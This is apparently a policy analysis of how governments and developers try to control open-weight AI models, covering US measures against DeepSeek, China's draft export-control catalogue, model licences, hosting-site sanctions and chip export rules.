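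Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer. It also barred contractors from using such AI in their work for the department, with possible exceptions for uses such as research and testing. Because the ban depends on the developer, it appears to cover even a downloaded copy that has no connection to China. The ban applies whether or not anyone finds a hidden fault in the weights, though such a fault could justify this much caution.

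The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, proposed similar limits across the federal government for AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such rules are milder than general bans because a government can choose its own suppliers, as any large customer does, and private American companies can still download and use DeepSeek's models for other work.

The administration could do more harm to Chinese developers by blacklisting them for distillation. The usual tool would be the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to obtain chips legally and therefore to train its next model. It would not by itself bar Americans from downloading the models Moonshot has already published, because the list covers exports to a company,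 not imports from it.

In July 2026, the administration threatened sanctions over covert distillation. One advantage of these over a ban on Chinese models is that they would punish fraud, which investigators can prove or disprove. But the Entity List applies to foreign companies, so an American developer that did the same thing would instead face a lawsuit or a dispute with its supplier.

### How the measures compare

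| Measure | Stated reason | Test used | Who was exempt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule's control on weights, January 2025 | Keeping the most advanced AI from hostile users | 10²⁶ operations, plus the recipient's country | Published weights, closed models weaker than the best open one, and companies from certain allied countries | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, before it took effect |
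| State bans on DeepSeek, from January 2025 | Data security | Developer | Private users | Took effect in 2025, with no end date announced at the time |
| Pentagon's removal of DeepSeek, December 2025 | Security of defence systems | Developer | Uses with a special exception, such as research | Became a legal duty in December 2025 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | National security, with a jailbreak described verbally | No published technical test; foreign nationality | At first no foreigners; from 26 June, staff of approved organisations, for Mythos 5 only | The Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, after a new safeguard and wider promises |
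| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Preparing a process for reviewing new models | No published technical test; approval of each partner | Approved partners | OpenAI described it as a short-term step |
| Sanctions over distillation | Covert copying of American models | Alleged conduct of foreign companies | American companies | Still a threat in July 2026 |

The Diffusion Rule was the only one of these measures with a public technical threshold, and it never took effect. The others sorted people or companies by nationality, employer or developer, or punished conduct unrelated to a model's danger. Technical evidence still mattered in the Anthropic case, where a jailbreak prompted the order and a better classifier helped end it. But a flaw in one model's safeguards can't explain why a Canadian lawyer lost access when, under the terms of the order, an American with the same skills could have kept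 it.

Six measures are too few to show that politics always overrides technical tests. One administration wrote the threshold and the next dropped it, so the rule may have failed more because the government changed than because of any flaw in thresholds. The list is also biased towards interventions, because the public would probably never hear about models that officials tested in private and found no reason to act on. Any such decisions would be evidence that technical findings do restrain officials. The Commerce Department could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing the results the four House members asked for, from testing every comparable model against the standard it had applied to Fable.

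## Why Chinese companies publish their models and how Beijing proposes to control it

Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights at any time, while Washington has few means of doing so. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) that Chinese officials had not seen an unacceptable risk in any of the leading releases up to August 2026. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed requiring companies to get a licence before publishing their most advanced models.

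The effect of such a rule will depend partly on why companies publish. If they publish for profit, they will keep applying for licences as long as publishing is profitable. If they publish to serve a state strategy, the releases could end when the strategy changes.

### Five explanations

Kotasthane and colleagues, in their paper for the Takshashila Institution, cite an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. They give five explanations for why Chinese companies would give such a model away, and think several apply at once.

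One explanation for why Chinese companies publish their models is that the models cost less to make than their quality suggests. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it trained R1 for $294,000 on 512 Nvidia chips, although this covers only the training that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1. Chinese companies save money through distillation and efficient designs. They also build on each other's published models, while closed American laboratories each pay to solve the same problems. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, claims that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies, for models that are 90 to 95% as capable. Low costs make it affordable to give a model away but don't give a company a reason to do it, and $200 million is a lot for a start-up to write off.

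Prestige is one reason Chinese companies publish their models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, wanted recognition from other engineers. In a 2024 interview he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned his company respect. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the world learned that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier. The Takshashila researchers find no evidence that the government had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think officials decided to back open models after seeing the response abroad.

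Free models may also hurt American rivals that charge for access to closed ones. A free model only has to be good enough that customers stop paying extra for a better one. In Lee's less aggressive account, Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share", and they all improve by studying each other's releases.

The government can help companies bear the cost. Provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20 to 50% of the cloud computing companies use for training. State-owned banks can lend cheaply because capital controls stop households from moving their savings abroad. This money attracted many competitors, and by early 2026 developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. The Takshashila researchers argue that a price war among so many well-funded rivals pushed prices towards zero and made free release the normal way to survive.

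China can also profit from free models by selling the goods and services needed to run them, such as solar panels, data-centre equipment and cloud services. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. The researchers credit much of the growth in its AI revenue to developers who built on free Qwen models and rented Alibaba's machines to run them. It is hard to know how many of those customers would have come to Alibaba anyway.

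Prestige abroad and cheap state funding depend mostly on government policy, while low costs and cloud sales are business concerns. Both the government and the companies would welcome harm to American rivals. These reasons alone are therefore not enough to determine whose strategy the releases reflect.

### Companies that change their minds

Over the past three years, Chinese companies seem to have decided for themselves whether to publish their models, much more than they have followed a state strategy. Companies choosing for themselves should differ according to what they sell and change course when their business changes, whereas companies acting mainly on state strategy should behave much alike and keep publishing even when it loses them customers.

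Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba then kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed as well. With Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing its largest models, but it asked other companies that host them for a share of their revenue.

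Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open models when R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, said the company realized it could publish a model and still earn money from hosted access and partnerships, if it was willing to "expand the cake" before taking its share. He also said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API", though they may accept the same model on their own machines.

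Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has changed his position most openly. In March 2024 he said that if he had a leading model, publishing it "would very likely be irrational", and that only laggards would do so. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2. Yang then said that publishing doesn't improve the base model but helps find customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of it.

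Yang's earlier remark implies that a Chinese company would stop publishing its models if it took the lead. Moonshot has not yet faced that choice, because Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models but was three months behind the closed ones in early December.

Openness also began as a way to catch up. Meinhardt and colleagues trace it to 2022, when Washington restricted chip exports in October and OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next month. Many Chinese developers hurried to respond by building their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama. Webster adds that start-ups later wanted the kind of attention DeepSeek had won, to help them attract investors and staff.

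A shortage of chips may be another motive, because a company that can't serve all its users can publish the weights and let others run the model. The Takshashila researchers reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has the largest cloud infrastructure in China, publishes the most models, while smaller companies with less compute have often tried to charge for access first. But Alibaba's decision to hold back its strongest Qwen 3.6 model suggests that chips do matter. Webster thinks it did so because it has the machines to serve users itself and wants to sell them other cloud services. A start-up without those machines gives up less by publishing its weights.

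The Chinese government has paid part of the companies' costs and left them free to publish their models. It has influenced the releases considerably but has not directed them.

### The "two loops"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives Beijing's planning more credit. Its March 2026 report, which Kotasthane and colleagues summarise, describes two loops that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, companies publish models, developers around the world adapt and improve them, and the companies use what those developers learn. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use the models at scale and produce data about real work, which developers use to train better models. The commission calls this "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls, but a coherent doctrine".

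If the commission is right, American chip controls have a limited effect, because they make training harder but don't stop a factory from collecting data about its own machines.

The physical loop doesn't require open weights, however. A car factory in Hefei could collect the same data using a closed Chinese model. This loop explains why Beijing wants cheap AI at home much better than it explains why Beijing lets companies publish their models abroad. The digital loop does need openness, and Chinese developers clearly learn from each other's releases. But Yang's comment that publishing K2 did nothing for the base model suggests that outside developers contribute less than the commission thinks.

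The word "doctrine" also implies that somebody planned for Chinese companies to publish their models. Webster notes that the government's 2017 AI plan already called for "open source and openness", long before anyone was publishing large language models. At the time, the phrase meant sharing technology in general. The companies' reversals since then are hard to explain as part of a plan, although officials may well have built a doctrine around a success they had not designed.

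An open conflict between a company and the government would show which of the two explanations is right more clearly than any of this evidence. For example, officials might press a company to publish a model it wanted to sell, or forbid it to publish one it wanted to give away.

### Openness and control in July 2026

Officials were discussing limits by the summer. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, dates the first Reuters report on the talks to 7 July. AsiaOne reports that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

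OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials, besides worrying about hacking, asked AI companies and chipmakers how to keep advanced technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea, at the meetings with the AI companies, of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

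On 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Foreign commentators focused on his statement that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that this was part of the first of Xi's four views. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014, and the country's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both.

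Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He expects officials to stop a release only if they see a security risk that they can't reduce by other means and that outweighs the economic benefits and good publicity. He doubts that fear of dissidents will be the reason, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks a cyberattack or a biological weapon is a more likely trigger. If investigators traced a disaster to a Chinese model, China could face recriminations like those that followed the Covid pandemic. Officials may also feel that they have time, because American models are ahead and their developers will probably meet new dangers first.

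Cheung and Wang think Beijing has gone further towards a decision and is converging on graded control. Their main evidence is a scheme that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed in May at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court had organised:

1. Companies would file a notice with regulators for basic and general-purpose open-source technology.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
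3. Companies would not publish core national security technology at all, or only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining graded control to the public.

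Scholars' proposals are weak evidence of what a government will do, and Cheung and Wang acknowledge that none had reached legislation. Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept releasing models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the day before Xi spoke and published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that officials might not mind because few people have enough compute to run such a model on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

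### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft rules. Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the draft the same day in an interview carried by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026). The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 荣, 2026) gives most of the numerical limits.

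The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. It treats AI in roughly four ways.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Ban | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code; large models with China's "core data" in their training; high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence | Using AI to find software vulnerabilities; large models with "important data" in their training; the core technology of large models that meet any one of three tests; some agents, chip designs and computing clusters |
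| Automatic licence | Publishing restricted AI technology as open source; running it on the company's own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| No control | Technology that is already public; access through an API, app or website; lightweight versions on a user's own device |

A large model meets the three tests if its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The compute threshold is the same as in the abandoned American Diffusion Rule.

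The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A hospital in Kenya that sends questions to a model on DeepSeek's servers would receive answers but no technology, so the draft wouldn't apply, however powerful the model is. But DeepSeek would need a licence to install an unpublished model of the restricted kind in the hospital's own data centre. The American order to Anthropic in June did nearly the reverse, restricting hosted access while published weights stayed unrestricted.

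The draft does not restrict weights that a company has already published, which count as public technology. A new model above one of the limits would need a licence when it is published. Its weights would then also be public, and anyone could pass them on without permission, so Beijing would have only one chance to intervene in each release. For open-source releases, the ministry promises automatic licences that would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report.

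Chen's three levels are easy to recognise in the draft, but he would have required a security assessment before a company published a frontier model, while the ministry chose the much milder automatic licence. Cheung and Wang were largely right about the form of the rules. Webster is still right that Beijing hasn't settled the balance when it comes to how officials will apply them.

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must also register if the ministry tells them to. The duty began on 16 October and covers deals that were already under way. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what price. The public could comment on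 the draft until 15 November.

### How the compute and size tests come apart

The tests for compute and size can give opposite answers about the same model. The reason is a common design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The weights in use are its active parameters, and they largely determine how much computation training takes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

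Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 9% of the Chinese compute limit and slightly below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But the model could have 2.5 trillion parameters in total and use only 2% of them at a time, in which case it would need a licence because of its size. To reach the compute limit as well, its developer would have to train it on about 330 trillion tokens, eleven times as many.

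A model that uses all its weights for every token can instead exceed the compute limit while staying under the size limit. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, half the size limit, on the same 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well over the compute limit.

Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0. The controls exempt the first two because their weights are public, but cover Ernie 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the size threshold at 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong ranks it among the world's top ten, which would bring it under the controls if DeepSeek had not already published the weights under an MIT licence.

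### Danger, rank and ownership

The spokesperson justified the AI controls mainly by the danger that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks. The bans and licences for hacking technology address this danger directly. But general-purpose models can also be hacking tools. In a test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. The ban on malicious-code technology will hardly affect open-weight releases if officials apply it only to specialised tools, but it could stop the release of the most capable models if they apply it to any model that can write such code. In that case, an automatic licence would not help a company whose technology is on the banned list.

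Training compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the Chinese limit has the same weaknesses as the EU's threshold, especially for distilled models.

Size is a worse measure of danger and may even rank models in the wrong order. Few attackers have the compute to run a model with 2 trillion parameters. Many more people could run a smaller model with the same hacking ability, and the size test would let it through.

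The top-ten test measures rank, so it always selects ten models, however dangerous or harmless they are, and a model can drop out simply because others have overtaken it. One could defend the test as a rough measure of marginal risk, since a model that trails ten others probably adds little to what attackers can already do. But if the ranking includes closed American models, a Chinese model in eleventh place might still be the most capable one that anybody could download. The choice of ranking also matters, because a model that writes excellent prose may be poor at finding software flaws.

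Engineers could at least test whether an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, exceeds the limits. According to Rong, an agent needs a licence if, for example, it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once with a set level of speed and consistency, or can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. These criteria measure ability, so a good travel-booking service might meet the second as easily as a hacker's assistant.

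Other parts of the draft protect what China owns. Rong describes the listed technologies as "core national assets" and thinks the Manus case shaped the rules. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks of the news, and in April 2026 the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Under the draft, a company that comes under foreign control must register listed technology, however safe its products are. Chinese analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also defend the draft as a way to stop core technology from leaving the country.

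The ministry says it will drop technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That is sensible if the aim is to protect a lead. It also makes some sense as a safety policy, because restricting what everyone already has does little, but an old technology can still be dangerous.

The Takshashila researchers had expected China to restrict open models only after it had gained more from openness. They named three thresholds: a few companies would dominate at home, foreign users would find it hard to leave Chinese systems, and free models would have cut rivals' prices about as far as they could. Foreign users can still leave quite easily, so at least one threshold had not been crossed when Beijing proposed its controls. Fear of misuse and of losing companies such as Manus explains the timing better. The researchers could reply that the draft doesn't yet restrict open releases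 much, which is true if the automatic licences are in fact granted automatically.

All Chinese exporters would face the same limits, and the spokesperson said that the draft targets no particular country. But access would not be fully neutral, because the ministry promises "more convenience and support" for some technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi announced in July. The stated purposes include building AI skills, sharing technology and writing common rules. A member might therefore get a restricted model more easily than a non-member with the same need, which is close to what the Takshashila researchers predicted for the organization.

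### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have registered. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the government, announced that both had completed the process and obtained rights to publish and to license their models abroad. The news rests on that announcement, since neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* points out that registration changed very little for people who already used DeepSeek's models, because those models had been available abroad all along.

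In the account, companies "obtain" a right, which implies more than filing a form. In the interview of 16 October, the ministry's spokesperson described registration as a way to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks. Neither the interview nor the announcement mentions approving registrations or grounds for refusing them. Either the account's wording is loose or officials already treat registration as a kind of permission.

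Much the same doubt applies to the automatic licences, and it affects almost everything in the draft that matters to users of open weights. If a licence arrives the day a company applies, Beijing will have a useful record of releases and users will notice no change. But the ministry's word "basically" leaves room for officials to ask for more information or delay an application. The licence would then become a review before publication, with criteria that nobody outside the government knows, and companies might hold back their strongest models without any formal refusal.

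Release dates are one way to check whether the registration rule delays publication. In July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a hosted service. In the autumn, with the rule in force, it took 12 days to do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, well above the size limit. Whatever Moonshot had to file, it still published by the date it had promised. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would be a harder test, because the ministry would have to choose between keeping its promise to open-source developers and guarding against the danger it gave as its reason for the controls.

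## How licences, hosting sites and chips limit the use of free models

Now that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, anyone who wants to limit the model's use has to do so through its licence, the sites that host it or the chips that run it. Some of these give much firmer control than others.

### Licences that exclude places or users

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use a model for any purpose in any country, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices when they pass it on. Apache 2.0 also gives users permission to use the developer's patents, which they lose if they bring a patent suit over the model. A developer can choose stricter terms for its next model but can't realistically take back the permission it has already given.

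Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, wrote narrower terms for its Hunyuan models. The licence it used in 2025 grants rights everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It also forbids using or displaying the model's output there. Read literally, the licence allows a Canadian company to write an advertisement with Hunyuan but not to show it in Paris.

Regulation is the most likely reason Tencent's licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, although the licence doesn't give one. Tencent avoids the AI Act's duties by staying out of the EU market, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. The UK has no comparable law, so Tencent may have been worried about data protection or copyright there. State policy is unlikely to be the reason, because the licence excludes several American allies but not the United States.

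Meta's exclusion is narrower. The licences for Llama 4, and for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images, grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but Europeans may still use products that others have built with the models. A German hospital can't adapt Llama 4 itself, but it may buy an American product that contains it. In July 2024 Meta blamed the exclusion on "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

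Other exclusions are commercial. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a Llama model must ask Meta for a separate licence, and Tencent sets the limit at 100 million. Moonshot requires high-revenue companies to make an agreement with it before reselling access to Kimi K3. These terms keep a developer's largest rivals from profiting from its work, wherever those rivals are based.

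Meta's ban on military use now follows state policy. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to allied governments.

Licence restrictions are hard to enforce against an army or an anonymous user, and their legal basis is uncertain. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which come from a largely automated process. If it doesn't, the developer must rely on a contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from Hugging Face, but other users have posted copies that anyone can download without doing so.

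A regional exclusion can have legal effects even if the developer never sues. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission treats a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU market after the developer has clearly excluded that market. The company then takes on the duties under the AI Act, which gives European companies a good reason to respect the exclusion.

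### What sanctions can do to a download site

The Entity List restricts what people may sell to the companies on it. The US Treasury's blocking sanctions go further by freezing a company's American assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. If the Treasury imposed them on Moonshot, Hugging Face would have to close Moonshot's account and probably remove its official files. It is less clear what Hugging Face would have to do about copies that other people had posted under an open licence.

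Sanctions have already affected sites that host software. In July 2019 GitHub, a code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Users there lost access to their private projects and paid services, some without a chance to save their work, but could still reach public projects. In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had given it permission to serve Iranian developers fully. If a model site applied GitHub's 2019 restrictions, a student in Tehran could still download Qwen but couldn't keep a private fine-tuned version on the site.

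Sanctions can also limit who helps run an open project. In October 2024 a senior Linux developer removed about a dozen Russians from the project's list of maintainers, the people who review changes to each part of the code. He cited "various compliance requirements", and another developer later explained that the project couldn't list people whose employers were under American sanctions. The Russians could still download, run and alter Linux, but they no longer had a formal say in its next version.

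The case of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, comes closest to an order against a published file. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and GitHub took down the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted a copy. The next month the Treasury made clear that Americans could copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. Almost anyone could still get the code throughout, though the sanctions continued to bar Americans from using the service.

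An order against a model might also fail in court. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". It is unclear whether a model's weights count as such materials.

Copies elsewhere limit the effect of any order to a hosting site. Alibaba runs its own model site, ModelScope, and Chinese users already depend on sites other than Hugging Face, which China has blocked since 2023. People can also share weights directly between computers, as they did with Meta's first Llama model after it leaked in March 2023. Even a 2,000-gigabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Users can check that nobody has altered a copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published.

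A ban would still deter many users. An American bank would probably drop a banned model at once, though attackers would not. MacCarthy wants to outlaw open models that fail a safety review. In his essay for Tech Policy Press, he expects a ban to drive them underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web. He sees data centres and customers outside American jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem.

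### How many chips a large model needs

A copied file is useless without a machine that can hold it. The minimum number of chips depends on three quantities:

chips ≥ parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size limit in China's draft rules, takes up 2,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100, which has been the standard chip for such work, has 80 gigabytes, and the newer H200 has 141.

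| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte chips | 141-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 |
| Half a byte | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 |

Developers reduce each number in a model to half a byte through quantization, which means storing it less precisely. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Moonshot built one version of Kimi K2 to run at this precision. He added that some research has found a loss of quality in models compressed this far.

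The numbers in the table are minimums. Twenty-five H100s have exactly 2,000 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would leave no room for the text the model is working on. If the operator reserves a fifth of each chip's memory for that text, it needs 32 chips (four of the usual eight-chip servers) at one byte per parameter, or 16 chips (two servers) at half a byte. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because the next token may use different weights.

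At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, 16 chips cost $480,000 before electricity, networking and staff. A hospital group, a university or a well-funded criminal gang could afford that. Individuals therefore cannot afford to run large open models, but most organisations can, if they are allowed to buy the chips.

### Who may buy American chips

From October 2022, American companies needed a licence to ship the best AI chips to China, and officials normally refused it. In December 2025, President Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. Officials now decide case by case. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece, they have approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as having ties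 to the Chinese military. Approval doesn't mean the chips have arrived, but if all were H200s, they could hold more than 100,000 copies of the half-byte model in the table.

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country. The Commerce Department tried to limit this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an export licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, whichever model they want to run.

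The same rule added a licence requirement for five countries where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Together with the older controls, it affects buyers as follows.

| Buyer of advanced American chips | Is an export licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company with headquarters in China, wherever it operates | Yes |
| A buyer in Qatar or another Gulf state | Yes |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports |
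| A data centre anywhere that supplies significant computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
| A buyer in most other countries, such as Japan or Kenya, without such customers | Generally no |

An Indonesian hospital that wants to run Qwen, a Chinese model, on its own Nvidia chips now depends on an export licence that Washington may refuse. It can avoid waiting for the licence by renting from an American cloud company with a data centre in Jakarta. The licensing rule allows the hospital to use Qwen but encourages it to do so on machines that an American company controls.

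### What counts as significant computing

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

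That is about 30 times the 25 chips needed to hold the 2-trillion-parameter model, so a Chinese company could rent enough machines in Malaysia to run many copies and stay below the limit. The limit constrains training more. If 760 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about a tenth of China's proposed limit. The rule therefore mainly restricts companies that train frontier models or serve very large numbers of users.

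The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work and data as a unified whole. Separate centres that each stayed below the limit would appear to be exempt, but a large training run is hard to split between machines that aren't closely connected. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

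The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre begins to supply significant computing to Chinese companies after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one, or they "face future export restrictions". The systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a court may narrow the rule.

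The rule does not cover renting itself, because it applies when hardware moves or its use changes. It also relies on what exporters know about a data centre's customers, and a customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The Senate has its own version but has not passed it.

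Much of the evidence suggests that the gaps matter. *The China syndrome* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It also cites research from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that attributes a quarter of China's AI compute to remote access. Adding the two shares together would be risky, because smugglers hide their sales and the two organisations may define China's total differently. Even if both estimates are too high by half, Chinese companies have obtained a good deal of computing power by getting around the rules.

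The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The processing threshold is a technical measure that anyone can calculate, but it applies only to customers from the listed countries. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model weights, moving American policy further towards controlling machines.

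### Chinese chips as an alternative

Buyers who can't get American chips may turn to Chinese ones. Chan reports that Chinese designs made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Huawei has also made its new chips more compatible with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers write programs for, so that switching takes less work.

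Individual Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's best and have less memory. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. This is a serious handicap for a company training a frontier model on hundreds of thousands of chips, but it matters much less to a ministry that needs a few dozen to run a model somebody else has trained.

Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so they have to print the same layer several times with older machines. This raises costs and spoils more of the chips. China has a prototype of the more advanced kind of machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. The November rule also made it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to use foreign factories, because it gave them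 fewer ways to show that a factory may make and ship their chips without a licence.

Foreign buyers also have a legal worry. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that companies using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A small company in Kenya might ignore that warning, but a bank with a branch in New York would probably not. Exports are also likely to stay limited for now because China itself is short of advanced chips.

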